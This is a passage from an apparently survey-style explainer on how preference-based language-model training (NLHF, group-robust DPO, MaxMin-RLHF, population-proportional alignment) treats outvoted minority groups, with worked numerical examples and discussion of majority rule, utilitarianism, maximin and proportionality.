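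The 13 points may have a less worrying explanation. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the whole scale. Filtering out the second person would then remove a more permissive view of harm in the name of quality control. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

They also considered whether the inconsistent annotators were careless, but inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and depended on the wording and content of the prompt. Demographic traits, political views and personality explained little or none of the inconsistency, so these results give developers no grounds for treating a minority group's answers as less reliable than other groups' answers.

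People can give consistent answers to less demanding questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise accept that people have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other. Stability is most in doubt for questions of value, where minorities are also most likely to care about the result.

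Letting annotators say they have no preference removes some of the noise with little downside. HUMAINE's participants declared a tie in only 10% of their overall judgments, but in 65% of their judgments about trust, ethics and safety. If the researchers had forced a choice, many of those ties would have become guesses, and a developer might have read them as evidence that the public was evenly divided over which model to trust.

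## What do worst-group objectives protect, and at what price?

A developer who worries that the same people keep losing can change what the training guards against. NLHF and worst-group objectives are both minimax problems, but they have different adversaries. In NLHF the adversary picks a rival policy, and the whole population votes between the two. In a worst-group objective the adversary picks a group, and the policy is judged by how well it serves that group:

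max over π, min over g, of U_g(π),

where U_g(π) is the average utility that members of group g get from policy π. The sizes of the groups don't appear in the formula. The best achievable value isn't fixed at one half either, as it is in NLHF. It depends on how far the groups' preferences conflict.

### Opposed groups, large and small

Suppose again that a majority prefers response y and a minority prefers response z, and that each person gets 1 from their favourite and 0 from the other. If the policy answers z with probability q, each member of the majority gets 1 − q on average and each member of the minority gets q. The lower of these two averages is highest when q is one half, whatever the sizes of the groups.

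| Split | Policy | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average utility | Win rate against always y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | Unbeaten | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 60/40 | Max-min | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 45% |
| 99/1 | Unbeaten | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 99/1 | Max-min | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 25.5% |

When the groups split 60/40, the protection reduces average utility fairly little. At 99/1 it reduces average utility by nearly half, and the objective gives the 1% the same protection whether they are a persecuted minority or a handful of pranksters.

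The worst-off group isn't always the minority, though. In the earlier example of unequal stakes, each member of the 60% gets a utility of 0.55 from y and 0.45 from z, while each member of the 40% gets 0 from y and 1 from z. The max-min policy again answers z half the time, which gives both groups 0.5. Always answering z would double the minority's utility to 1 and lower the majority's by only 0.05, but the majority would then be the worst-off group, so max-min rules it out.

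In the three-group cycle, the max-min policy chooses each response a third of the time. The three groups' utilities from any response add up to 1.5, so no policy can give every group more than 0.5, and only equal probabilities give all three exactly 0.5.

| Policy | Group a (45%) | Group b (35%) | Group c (20%) | Average utility | Lowest win rate against a fixed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
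| Unbeaten | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Bradley-Terry, no KL penalty | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.575 | 35% |
| Max-min | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 45% |

Here the max-min policy has the same average utility as the unbeaten policy and spreads it evenly across groups, but a policy that always answers B wins 55% of comparisons against it.

With many prompts, the max-min objective averages each group's utility over all of them before taking the lowest. That lets it distinguish permanent from rotating minorities, which NLHF can't do. In the two populations of three equal groups described earlier, two groups outvote the third on every prompt. If the groups take turns losing, following the majority gives each group its favourite on 67% of prompts. No policy can do better for all three, so max-min follows the majority too. If group 3 always loses, max-min gives it its favourite half the time. But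 averaging also allows a policy to serve a group badly on questions about religion if it serves that group well enough on questions about cooking.

### Group-robust DPO

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, built this kind of adversary into DPO. For a comparison in which someone chose y over z, let

h = log(π(y)/μ(y)) − log(π(z)/μ(z)),

where μ is the reference policy. So h measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the chosen response. DPO's loss is −log σ(τh), with τ the strength of the KL penalty. Writing L_g(π) for the average loss on group g's comparisons, group-robust DPO solves

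min over π, max over g, of L_g(π).

Picking the group with the highest loss is equivalent to picking weights α_g that add up to 1 and maximise Σ α_g · L_g(π), since the best choice puts all the weight on the worst group. The algorithm adjusts these weights gradually:

1. It draws a comparison at random from the pooled data and notes its group, g.
2. It multiplies α_g by exp(η · loss · N/N_g), where η is a step size, N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from group g. It then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.
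3. It updates the policy to reduce the loss on that comparison, with a step proportional to α_g · N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g compensates for how rarely a small group's comparisons appear. If one group's loss stays 0.2 above another's and η is 0.01, its weight relative to the other group's grows about 7.4-fold in 1,000 steps. Ramesh and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, averaging the policies' parameters over T steps gives a policy whose worst-group loss approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/√T. The loss is convex when training changes only a network's last layer.

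The result depends heavily on whether the prompt reveals the user's group. Suppose it doesn't, and one group's majority prefers y while the other's prefers z. If training leaves the reference model's odds unchanged, h is zero and every group's loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Shifting the odds towards either response raises the loss of the group that prefers the other, so the worst-group loss is lowest when the policy doesn't move. A minority whose favourite came up 5% of the time in the reference model still gets it 5% of the time, whereas max-min utility would raise that to 50%. The same happens in the three-group cycle if the data cover all pairs equally.

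Ramesh and colleagues avoid this standstill by adding the group's name or description to the prompt, so the policy can answer y to one group and z to the other. They also prove that the robust and ordinary objectives, when stated in terms of rewards, have the same ideal policy in this setting, because the groups don't have to share an answer. With group labels, the robust objective therefore determines how a model with limited data and capacity divides its effort, without having to put one group's preference ahead of the other's.

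Their main test from 2024 was of this kind, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, the country's most popular answer counted as the chosen response and a random other answer as the rejected one. The researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, with a variant of DPO that pushes h towards a fixed target instead of ever higher. Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than the ordinary version, and narrowed the gap between countries.

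The training put extra weight on two countries whose answers were hard to predict from the start. If the groups are numbered in the order Ramesh and colleagues list the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of any country. So the method helped groups that were hard to predict, which need not be the groups that majority rule would outvote. The training data also included only each country's most popular answer, which removed every minority within a country before training began.

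A newer test found little benefit from reweighting groups alone. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained two small models on comparisons derived from a dataset of emotional texts, then changed the proportions of six groups at test time. On one model, worst-group accuracy was 76.2% with ordinary DPO and 76.8% with the group-robust method. On the other, it was 83.4% with both. Guarding against reworded prompts instead raised the first model's worst-group accuracy to 80.4%. But these groups were clusters of similar texts, so the test is better evidence about the algorithm than about people who disagree. Ramesh and colleagues expect little advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

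### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues, whose lower bound on a distinctive group's loss came up earlier, proposed a method that produces one policy for everyone and doesn't need demographic labels. It does need to know which comparisons came from the same person. First it sorts people into clusters:

1. Start with one reward model per cluster.
2. Assign each person to the cluster whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together.
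3. Retrain each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeat until the assignments settle.

Then, at each step of policy training, it calculates the average reward that the current policy receives from each cluster's reward model, picks the cluster with the lowest average, and updates the policy to increase that cluster's reward, with a KL penalty.

In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators for each pair of groups, and the clustering assigned every annotator to the correct group after four rounds. For the two groups that disagreed about whether answers should be friendly, the table compares the method's win rates over the original model with the single-reward figures reported earlier.

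| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.78% | 55.56% |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 55.85% | 52.62% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 56.00% | 45.00% |

MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from evenly split annotators, so it is fairer to compare its 55.56% with the single reward trained at 1:1 than with the 45.00% baseline. This shrinks its advantage from more than 10 points to about 3, which is one or two of the 50 test prompts. But across three pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF did better than the 1:1 single reward for all six groups, by 0.8 to 8 points.

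Chakraborty and colleagues also repeated their small film-review test, and this time the model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. Compromise is easy in this case because a short, positive review gives both groups what they want.

### When the worst-off group is small

Even when an objective ignores group sizes, each group's preferences still have to be learned from data, and a small group supplies little. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reports this weakness in MaxMin-RLHF. In reruns of the film-review test with progressively smaller minorities, the minority's results came close to the majority's only when it supplied at least about 20% of the data.

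One alternative assumes that groups share some tastes. It describes each response by a few traits, learned from everyone's comparisons, and gives each group its own weights on those traits. The published error bound shrinks with the total number of comparisons, even for a group that contributed none. That can't be right, since a group's weights have to come from its own answers. The basic idea is still sound, because a minority group needs less data to learn a few weights than to learn a whole reward model.

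The researchers tested both methods on film reviews and school maths problems, using simulated groups. The table shows the minority's average score. A policy with access to the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths.

| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
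| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing traits helped most when the minority was tiny. On maths, MaxMin-RLHF did better than trait sharing once the minority supplied 15% of the data. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which suggests that luck in training affects these figures. Mukherjee and colleagues designed both tasks so that the groups shared a preference, for short reviews in one task and correct answers in the other. A minority whose tastes don't resemble anyone else's would gain less from the majority's data.

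### Guarding against wrong labels or rewards

Several methods with "robust" in their names do not involve groups. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-PRO, which guards against errors in the recorded share of votes for each response. If the recorded share is s, DPO-PRO trains against the worst-case share within √(ρ · s(1 − s)) of s, where a larger ρ allows for more error.

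With ρ = 0.04, the adversary can shrink a 60% majority to 50.2%, but a 90% majority only to 84%. The trained policy therefore stays close to the reference model's odds on the divided prompt and moves much further from them on the lopsided one. An outvoted minority may benefit, since a narrow majority no longer pulls the policy strongly toward its answer. But the minority benefits only to the extent that the reference model already gave its preferred answer, and the method does little for a minority that consistently loses 90/10. If each pair has just one vote, s is 0 or 1, the adversary can't change it, and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO.

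Another family of methods guards against errors in the reward model. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the adversary change response scores within a fixed budget. They aim for the highest average reward across all users, so a minority counts only in proportion to its size.

Their results do show that the effect of caution on performance depends on how the worst case is defined. The standard approach maximises the lowest reward the policy might earn. In their tests, its best score from a separate reward model was 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary training. They proposed instead minimising the policy's largest possible *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for the same set of scores. That version scored 1.43. Regret is also useful for groups, because a group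 can have a low reward under every possible policy.

### Does a high loss mean poor service?

Group-robust DPO gives more weight to groups with a high loss, but a group's loss can be high because its members answer carelessly. Suppose two equally large groups both prefer y to z. The first picks y 98% of the time, but the second picks it only 60% of the time because its members are often distracted. Even a model that predicted these percentages exactly would have a loss of 0.10 for the first group and 0.67 for the second.

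Suppose the prompt doesn't show the group, the reference model is even-handed and τ = 1. Ordinary DPO fits the pooled figure and answers y 79% of the time. Group-robust DPO fits the second group alone and answers y 60% of the time, which is worse for everyone, including the group it was supposed to protect. (With τ = 0.1 the harm nearly disappears, because the policy answers y about 98% of the time anyway.)

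One remedy is to use regret, which subtracts from each group's loss the lowest loss a model could achieve for that group. The policy in this example would then answer y about 82% of the time. The developer has to estimate those lowest losses, for instance by training a separate model for each group, and the estimate will be poor for a small group.

Subtracting can also hide a real problem. The second group's 60% might come from a lasting split, in which 40% of its members want z. Repeated comparisons by the same people would distinguish such a split from noise. They are probably worth collecting here, since otherwise the training may be fitting noise.

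### Comparing rewards between groups

MaxMin-RLHF avoids that problem by comparing rewards instead of losses, but it needs rewards that mean the same thing for every group. Preference comparisons can't show whether they do, because adding a constant to all of one group's scores leaves its preferences unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off. In the opposed 60/40 split, adding 0.5 to both of the minority's scores cuts the probability of z from 50% to 25%, and adding 1 cuts it to zero.

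A developer therefore has to choose a zero point for each group's reward, and each choice implies a different idea of fairness. One choice is to measure each group's gain over the reference model. If that model answers z 5% of the time, any change makes one of the two groups worse off, so the policy stays at 5%, as it does under group-robust DPO. Another is to measure each group's regret. In the example of unequal stakes, the policy would then answer z 91% of the time instead of 50%, because the minority has far more to lose. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change its regret, but the result depends on which responses are available, since a new response can raise the best that a group could have had.

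The scale of the scores matters too. Suppose the majority picks its favourite 98% of the time and the minority picks its own 73% of the time, because its members make more mistakes. The fitted scores then differ by 3.9 for the majority and 1.0 for the minority. If the developer sets each group's lower score to zero, max-min gives the minority its favourite 80% of the time. If the developer instead sets each group's higher score to zero, the minority gets its favourite only 20% of the time, even though the comparisons are the same.

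Mukherjee and colleagues state a lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy spreads probability most evenly over the responses. Careless answers flatten a group's scores, which evens out its ideal policy, so noise could make a group look worst off here too. The lemma can't hold for every choice of zero point for the scores, because adding a constant to a group's scores changes its reward but not its ideal policy.

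Ratings on a common scale would help, although people use scales differently. Without them, "the worst-off group" is partly the developer's decision.

### Groups that nobody named

Like the groupwise version of NLHF, a worst-group objective protects only the groups the developer lists. If the developer lists age groups but preferences divide by religion, the policy may follow the religious majority in every age group.

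Clustering people by their choices can find a division that no demographic label reveals, but it takes several comparisons per person on prompts where the clusters disagree. If people pick their own cluster's favourite 80% of the time on such prompts, one comparison puts a person in the wrong cluster 20% of the time, three comparisons about 10% and nine about 2%. Many annotators judge few prompts, and most of those prompts may not divide the clusters.

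The developer also chooses the number of clusters. With two clusters and three kinds of people, the smallest kind usually ends up inside a larger cluster, where its members are outvoted again. Adding clusters leaves less data for each reward model, and Mukherjee and colleagues found MaxMin-RLHF to be weak when data is scarce. More clusters also make it more likely that one consists of a few careless or malicious annotators, who could then pull the policy halfway towards answers that nearly everyone else dislikes.

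Listing the same group twice does no harm. Splitting the 60% into two groups with identical preferences leaves the max-min policy at 50/50, because the lowest utility is still the same. But the list does need to include each distinct set of preferences.

### Trading the worst group against the average

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that guarding against the worst case can lower average performance, and they suggest blending the two aims. Applied to utilities, their proposal is to maximise

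(1 − χ) · (average utility) + χ · (lowest group utility),

where χ runs from 0 to 1. This sounds like a dial, but in simple cases it works like a switch. In the opposed 60/40 split, raising the probability of z by 0.1 lowers the average by 0.02 and raises the lowest utility by 0.1, up to the point where the groups are level. The gain outweighs the loss whenever χ is above 1/6. Below that value the policy never answers z, and above it the policy answers z half the time. At 99/1 the switch comes at a χ of about 0.49.

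A developer who chose χ = 0.3 would protect the 40% minority fully and the 1% minority not at all. Many people would find that reasonable, and it answers the complaint that max-min lets a tiny group dictate half of the answers. But it doesn't give groups their proportional share. A KL penalty or a large number of prompts with different splits would smooth the jump between full protection and none. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work.

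Much of this conflict disappears if the model can tell users apart, as in the groupwise version of NLHF or group-robust DPO with labels in the prompt. The main drawback is then that both methods need data and information about users.

### Adding caution to NLHF

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) try to guard against bad outcomes while keeping NLHF's rival policy. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, they replace NLHF's average win rate, which hides how unevenly the wins are spread, with a *risk measure*, which gives extra weight to the worst cases. One example is the average over the worst tenth of outcomes.

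The worst cases can be prompts, annotator groups or the rival's responses. Horwitz and colleagues concentrate on the rival's responses, so their main method guards against answers that would beat the policy badly, but not against serving one group badly. They report better safety results and no statistically significant drop in win rate, but these findings don't show what happens to outvoted groups.

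Applying the risk measure to annotator groups would be closer to a worst-group objective, but it wouldn't necessarily help a minority. Suppose a developer uses no KL penalty and scores each response by its lowest win rate against the current policy in any group. In the opposed 60/40 split, if the current policy always answers y, then y ties in both groups and scores one half, while z loses every comparison within the majority and scores zero. Always answering y is therefore an equilibrium, and by the same argument so is always answering z.

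Win rates measure each group's outcome against the rival's answer, so any departure from the current answer makes some group lose. Max-min utility has no such bias towards the current answer, because it measures how well off each group is without reference to a rival. A strong enough KL penalty would leave a single equilibrium, but the reference model would then largely determine which answer that equilibrium favours.

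### No head-to-head test on human annotators

No published experiment seems to have trained separate policies with NLHF, Bradley-Terry rewards and a worst-group objective on comparisons from the same human annotators. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared self-play with reward training, but on invented populations. Chakraborty and colleagues compared max-min with a single reward, but used preferences from GPT-4. The five-country test used real people's survey answers, but compared only two versions of DPO. The coffee study came closest, since it used human ratings and measured each group's welfare under NLHF, but it generated the comparisons from those ratings and included neither Bradley-Terry training nor max-min.

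Community Alignment, which records who made each comparison, could support such an experiment. The measure would need to be chosen carefully, because NLHF does best on win rates in the whole population, while max-min does best on the utility of the worst-off group. A fair test would ask people from each group who had not supplied training data to both rate and compare all three models' answers. It would also need enough people from the smallest group to show whether a low score reflects poor service or a few noisy ratings.

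## What is an outvoted minority owed?

An experiment could show how well each method serves each group, but not which result is fair. Political philosophers disagree about what people who lose a vote can reasonably demand. Four of their answers are majority rule, utilitarianism, maximin and proportionality. The table applies each answer to three earlier examples that have two possible responses, and shows how often the model would give the minority's favourite response.

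| Principle | 60/40, equal stakes | 60/40, minority cares far more | 99/1, equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Utilitarianism | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Maximin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Proportionality | 40% | 40% | 1% |

### Majority rule as equal treatment

The best-known formal argument for majority rule is a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. It covers votes between two options, where the voting rule must name a winner or declare a tie. May required the rule to treat all voters alike and both options alike. He also required that if an option is tied or ahead and one more voter moves to its side, it wins. Only majority rule meets all these conditions. If the options have equal support, swapping their names leaves the count unchanged, so the rule has to declare a tie. One extra supporter then makes an option win, and further supporters keep it winning.

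Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, point out that May's theorem covers only two options, and they extend it to plurality voting. The theorem also excludes lotteries, because it requires a rule to name a winner or a tie. Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and follows their choice, treats all voters and both options equally too, and each new supporter raises an option's chances. So the theorem doesn't show that majority rule is the only way to treat people equally.

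Peter Singer makes a more direct moral argument, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy. He argues that when people disagree about how to arrange something they share, each in effect claims the right to be dictator, and that giving everyone an equal say is a fair compromise between these claims. Thomas Christiano adds that people need to be able to see that others treat them as equals, and that an equal say lets them see this even when they disagree about what justice requires.

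Both arguments concern decisions that people have to make together, whereas chatbot users don't all need the same answer. Yet the population preference gives people who would never send a given prompt as much say in the answer as those who would. The democratic case for majority rule is therefore weak for personal questions, whether or not the same people keep losing.

The case for majority rule is weaker when the same people always lose. In *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, the legal scholar Lani Guinier traces the fairness of majority rule to reciprocity. Members of today's majority may be in the minority tomorrow, so they have a reason to treat today's losers well. People also tend to assume that voters who lose in one district have like-minded representatives from another. Neither assumption holds if the same majority always wins everywhere.

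Preference training lacks some of the protection that even a legislature gives an outvoted minority. Annotators never meet, so a minority among them can't trade support on one prompt for a concession on another. An outvoted user could switch to another developer's model, but this helps only if the majority view was different among the people that model learned from.

*The Tyranny of the Majority*, a Boston Review piece on Guinier's work, objects that we can't judge a procedure by its results alone, because a fair chance of winning doesn't guarantee a win. That is a good reply to someone who loses occasionally, but an unbeaten policy gives a permanent minority no chance at all on prompts where it disagrees with the majority. Christiano accordingly holds in *The Constitution of Equality* that persistent minorities weaken a democracy's legitimate authority. Abizadeh goes further in *Counter-Majoritarian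 Democracy*, arguing that majoritarianism conflicts with political equality because it overlooks the power that people get from being numerous.

NLHF comes closest to majority rule, since without a KL penalty it always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. The penalty violates May's requirement to treat the options alike, because it favours answers the reference model already tends to give. In the 60/40 split, if the reference model gives the majority's answer 5% of the time and τ is 0.1, the trained policy gives it only about 13% of the time.

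### Counting how much people care

Utilitarians choose whatever produces the most wellbeing, so a strong preference counts for more than a weak one. This is why the intense minority in the table always gets its favourite.

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for this view. In 1953 he imagined a person who must choose for a society and has an equal chance of being any of its members. If they maximise expected utility, they will choose the option with the highest average utility. His 1955 theorem instead assumes that individual and social preferences all satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. Social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Equal weights require a further assumption about how to compare one person's utility with another's.

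The main objection to utilitarianism, which John Rawls made famous, is that it treats a society as if it were one person. I may accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, but if someone else gets the gain, I get nothing in return. When everyone has the same amount at stake, a permanent minority does no better under utilitarianism than under majority rule.

Peter Diamond raised another difficulty in 1967. Suppose two people have equal claims to something they can't divide. A utilitarian is indifferent between tossing a coin for it and giving it to the first person, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

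No method in common use matches utilitarianism closely. Bradley-Terry training picks the response with the highest average utility if each person's utilities are evenly spaced, while NLHF has the better worst-case guarantee. Both rely on comparisons, which contain little information about how much people care. A developer could ask people directly how much they care, but they would have a reason to exaggerate.

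### Putting the worst-off first

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing their place in society, but he denied that they could assign probabilities to the places they might occupy. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible, because their whole lives are at stake and they can't go back on the agreement. Inequalities are then acceptable only if they benefit the least advantaged. This answers the complaint against utilitarianism, since nobody at the bottom has to accept less so that people above them can have more.

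Harsanyi replied in 1975 that maximin is an unreasonable way to make decisions. Suppose you live in New York and are offered two jobs, a dull, badly paid one there and a wonderful one in Chicago. You would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Someone who looked only at the worst possible outcome would take the dull job. Similarly, in the 99/1 split, maximin would require a person with a 99% chance of being in the majority to give up a near-certain utility of 1 for a guaranteed 0.5.

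In 1974 Rawls wrote that his principle was meant for the basic institutions of society, not for small-scale matters such as how a doctor treats patients. The tone of a chatbot's answers looks more like a small-scale matter, although that could change if people came to depend on one model for education or public services.

Worst-group objectives come closest to Rawls, but they define "worst off" differently. Rawls measured advantage by rights, opportunities, income and wealth over a lifetime. A worst-group objective treats the group with the lowest reward as worst off, and that group might be well-paid lawyers who dislike long answers. A developer who wanted to follow Rawls would have to find out which users are disadvantaged in life, which can't be read from reward scores.

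### Averaging values gives a minority less than its share

Proportionality is easier to defend for small decisions, because it doesn't let a tiny group control half of them. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When not all claims can be met, a lottery at least gives each person a chance. On this view, if all users have an equal claim to an answer that suits them, a 40% minority should get its favourite 40% of the time.

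*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows that averaging everyone's values lets a minority prevail in less than its proportional share of disputes. The paper examines a proposal by Noothigattu and colleagues that uses data from the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The proposal describes each person's values as a list of weights on the features of an outcome, then averages the lists. The car picks the outcome that scores higher under the averaged weights.

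Feffer and colleagues consider two groups whose members all agree with each other. Each group's weights form a vector, and only its direction affects the choices. If the possible outcomes are spread evenly in all directions, the minority wins this fraction of the cases on which the groups disagree:

(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority).

| Angle between the groups | Cases won by a 20% minority | Cases won by a 40% minority |
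|---|---|---|
| 90° | 16% | 37% |
| 150° | 6% | 26% |

The more the groups disagree, the further the minority falls below its share, because the majority's weights cancel more of the minority's. If the two groups' values are exactly opposed, the minority never wins.

Strategic reporting makes matters worse for the minority. The majority can exaggerate its values in the direction away from the minority until the average matches what it really wants. The minority can exaggerate too, but it has less weight. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the groups reach a point where neither wants to change its report, the majority wins every disputed case. Sometimes no such point exists, which for a 40% minority happens when the angle between the groups is about 138° or more.

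Annotators who compare pairs of answers can't report their weights directly, so this result doesn't apply to NLHF or Bradley-Terry training. It does show that averaging two groups' values may be a poor compromise.

Random dictatorship avoids both problems. A minority wins in proportion to its size, and nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are picked. But Feffer et al. report objections that the rule leaves a lot to chance, that it seems unsuitable for momentous decisions, and that people may trust their colleagues' judgment more than a random stranger's.

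Fringe views are a further problem for a language model. If the model answered 100 million questions a day, a view held by 0.1% of people would determine 100,000 of the answers. A developer would have to exclude dangerous answers before the draw, and would need another rule to decide which answers are dangerous.

### Is a fair lottery any use to someone who gets one answer?

The draw gives a member of the 40% minority a 40% chance of getting their favourite answer instead of no chance, but they may still end up with the one they didn't want. Across all users, the share who get the answer they like less rises from 40% to 48%, and members of the majority could fairly ask why more people should be disappointed. The best reply, which Diamond and Broome suggest, is that a real chance is worth something in itself, but that is little consolation to someone with a single important question.

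Repeated use makes the lottery more attractive. Over 100 questions on which the groups disagree, a member of the minority would get their favourite about 40 times, and between 30 and 50 times in roughly 95% of cases. This requires the model to make a new draw for each question. If it drew once per user and kept the result, 60% of the minority would never get their favourite on these questions.

Planned turns can be better than a lottery for everyone. Suppose the groups disagree on ten prompts, four about religion and six about style. Each minority member gets a utility of 1 from a favourite answer about religion and 0.2 from one about style. For the majority, these values are reversed. Over the ten prompts, a lottery gives each minority member 2.08 on average and each majority member 4.08. If the minority instead decides the religious prompts and the majority decides the rest, they get 4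 and 6. Each group still wins its proportional share of prompts, but now wins the ones it cares about most. This requires the developer to know what each group cares about most.

### Population-proportional alignment

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim and colleagues turn proportionality into a condition that a training method can meet or fail. Let w(y) be the share of people whose favourite response is y, and π(y) the probability that the policy gives it. The policy satisfies *population-proportional alignment* at level α, a number above zero, if

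π(y) / w(y) ≥ α

for every response that is somebody's favourite. At α = 1, each favourite comes up exactly as often as its supporters' share of the population. At α = 0.5, each gets at least half of that. Second and third choices don't count.

Suppose 50.1% of people favour y and 49.9% favour z. Without a KL penalty, NLHF and Bradley-Terry training both produce a model that answers y every time. The model's probability of answering z, divided by the share of people who favour z, is 0/0.499 = 0, so neither method satisfies the condition at any positive α. For the same reason, a developer can't satisfy the condition with any method that always picks the Condorcet winner.

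Random dictatorship satisfies the condition perfectly, with α = 1. But a developer can't compute it from pairwise preferences, as Kim and colleagues show with two populations:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | One third each: ABC, BAC, CAB | Two thirds ABC, one third CBA |
| A over B | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A over C | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B over C | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Random dictatorship (A, B, C) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |

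The two populations produce identical comparisons, but B is the favourite of a third of people in the first and of nobody in the second. A developer who asked for first choices would see this difference. In the five-country YouGov study, for example, participants picked one of four responses, which is enough to run random dictatorship over those four.

### Estimating shares from comparisons

Kim and colleagues work with pairwise data anyway. Their method has two steps:

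1. For each response y, find u(y), its lowest win rate against any other response.
2. Give y a probability of u(y) divided by the sum of these numbers over all responses.

Users whose favourite is y prefer it to every alternative, so their share, w(y), is at most each of y's win rates and therefore at most u(y). Each favourite therefore gets at least 1/(the sum of all u) times its share, and the developer can calculate this factor from the comparisons alone.

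In the three-group cycle, the method's policy matches the group sizes exactly, because the lowest win rates of A, B and C (0.45, 0.35 and 0.20) add up to 1. The unbeaten policy gives those answers 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. Average utility is also higher under the method, at 0.52 instead of 0.50, although its policy wins only 46% of comparisons against one that always answers A.

In the two populations above, the method gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Every group then gets at least three quarters of its share, whichever population is real. But in the second population, a quarter of the answers are nobody's favourite.

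Compromise answers can gain a lot from this caution. In the earlier example where M lies between L and R, M is the favourite of only 10% of people, but its lowest win rate is 0.55. It gets 38% of the probability, while L and R, which are each the favourite of 45% of people, get 31% apiece.

Rewordings cause a more serious problem for language models. With two responses and a 60/40 split, the minority's favourite, z, correctly gets 40%. But if the model can word the majority's answer in ten ways that people like equally, each wording ties with the other nine, so its lowest win rate is 0.5. Shares are proportional to lowest win rates, so z's share falls to 0.4/5.4, or about 7%. To prevent this, a developer would have to group equivalent answers before calculating shares.

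Some loss is unavoidable with pairwise data. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population. If every comparison splits 50/50, the safest policy gives each response equally often. But the same splits could come from a population in which half the people rank one response first and the other half rank it last. With ten responses, the people who rank it first would get their favourite 10% of the time instead of 50%.

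### Trading proportionality for majority support

A developer can move gradually from proportional shares toward the majority's choice. Kim and colleagues do this by multiplying each u(y) by e^(b · u(y)) before dividing by the sum, where b controls how strongly the policy favours the leading response. In a 60/40 split, b = 0 gives 60/40, b = 1 gives about 65/35 and b = 10 gives about 92/8. As b grows without limit, the policy approaches always picking the response with the highest u(y), which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

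The experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In each of 50 runs, the method learned from 100,000 sampled comparisons. The last column of the table shows the lowest ratio of probability to population share for any film.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional method, b = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |

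Every group got at least about half of its share, but the win rate fell by about 18 percentage points. With a large b, the proportional method matched reward learning on both measures.

The method also limits what a group can gain by lying. A group with share w cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, which is 60% for a group with a 20% share. In the film test, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under reward learning, 1.2 under NLHF and less than 0.1 under the proportional method with b = 1.

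Results for a language model were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, to name a favourite colour from ten, using 1,000 simulated people. With b = 0, the model's lowest ratio was 0.088, compared with zero for DPO. But a policy that named all ten colours equally often would score at least 0.1, so the trained model did worse than a policy that needs no preference training.

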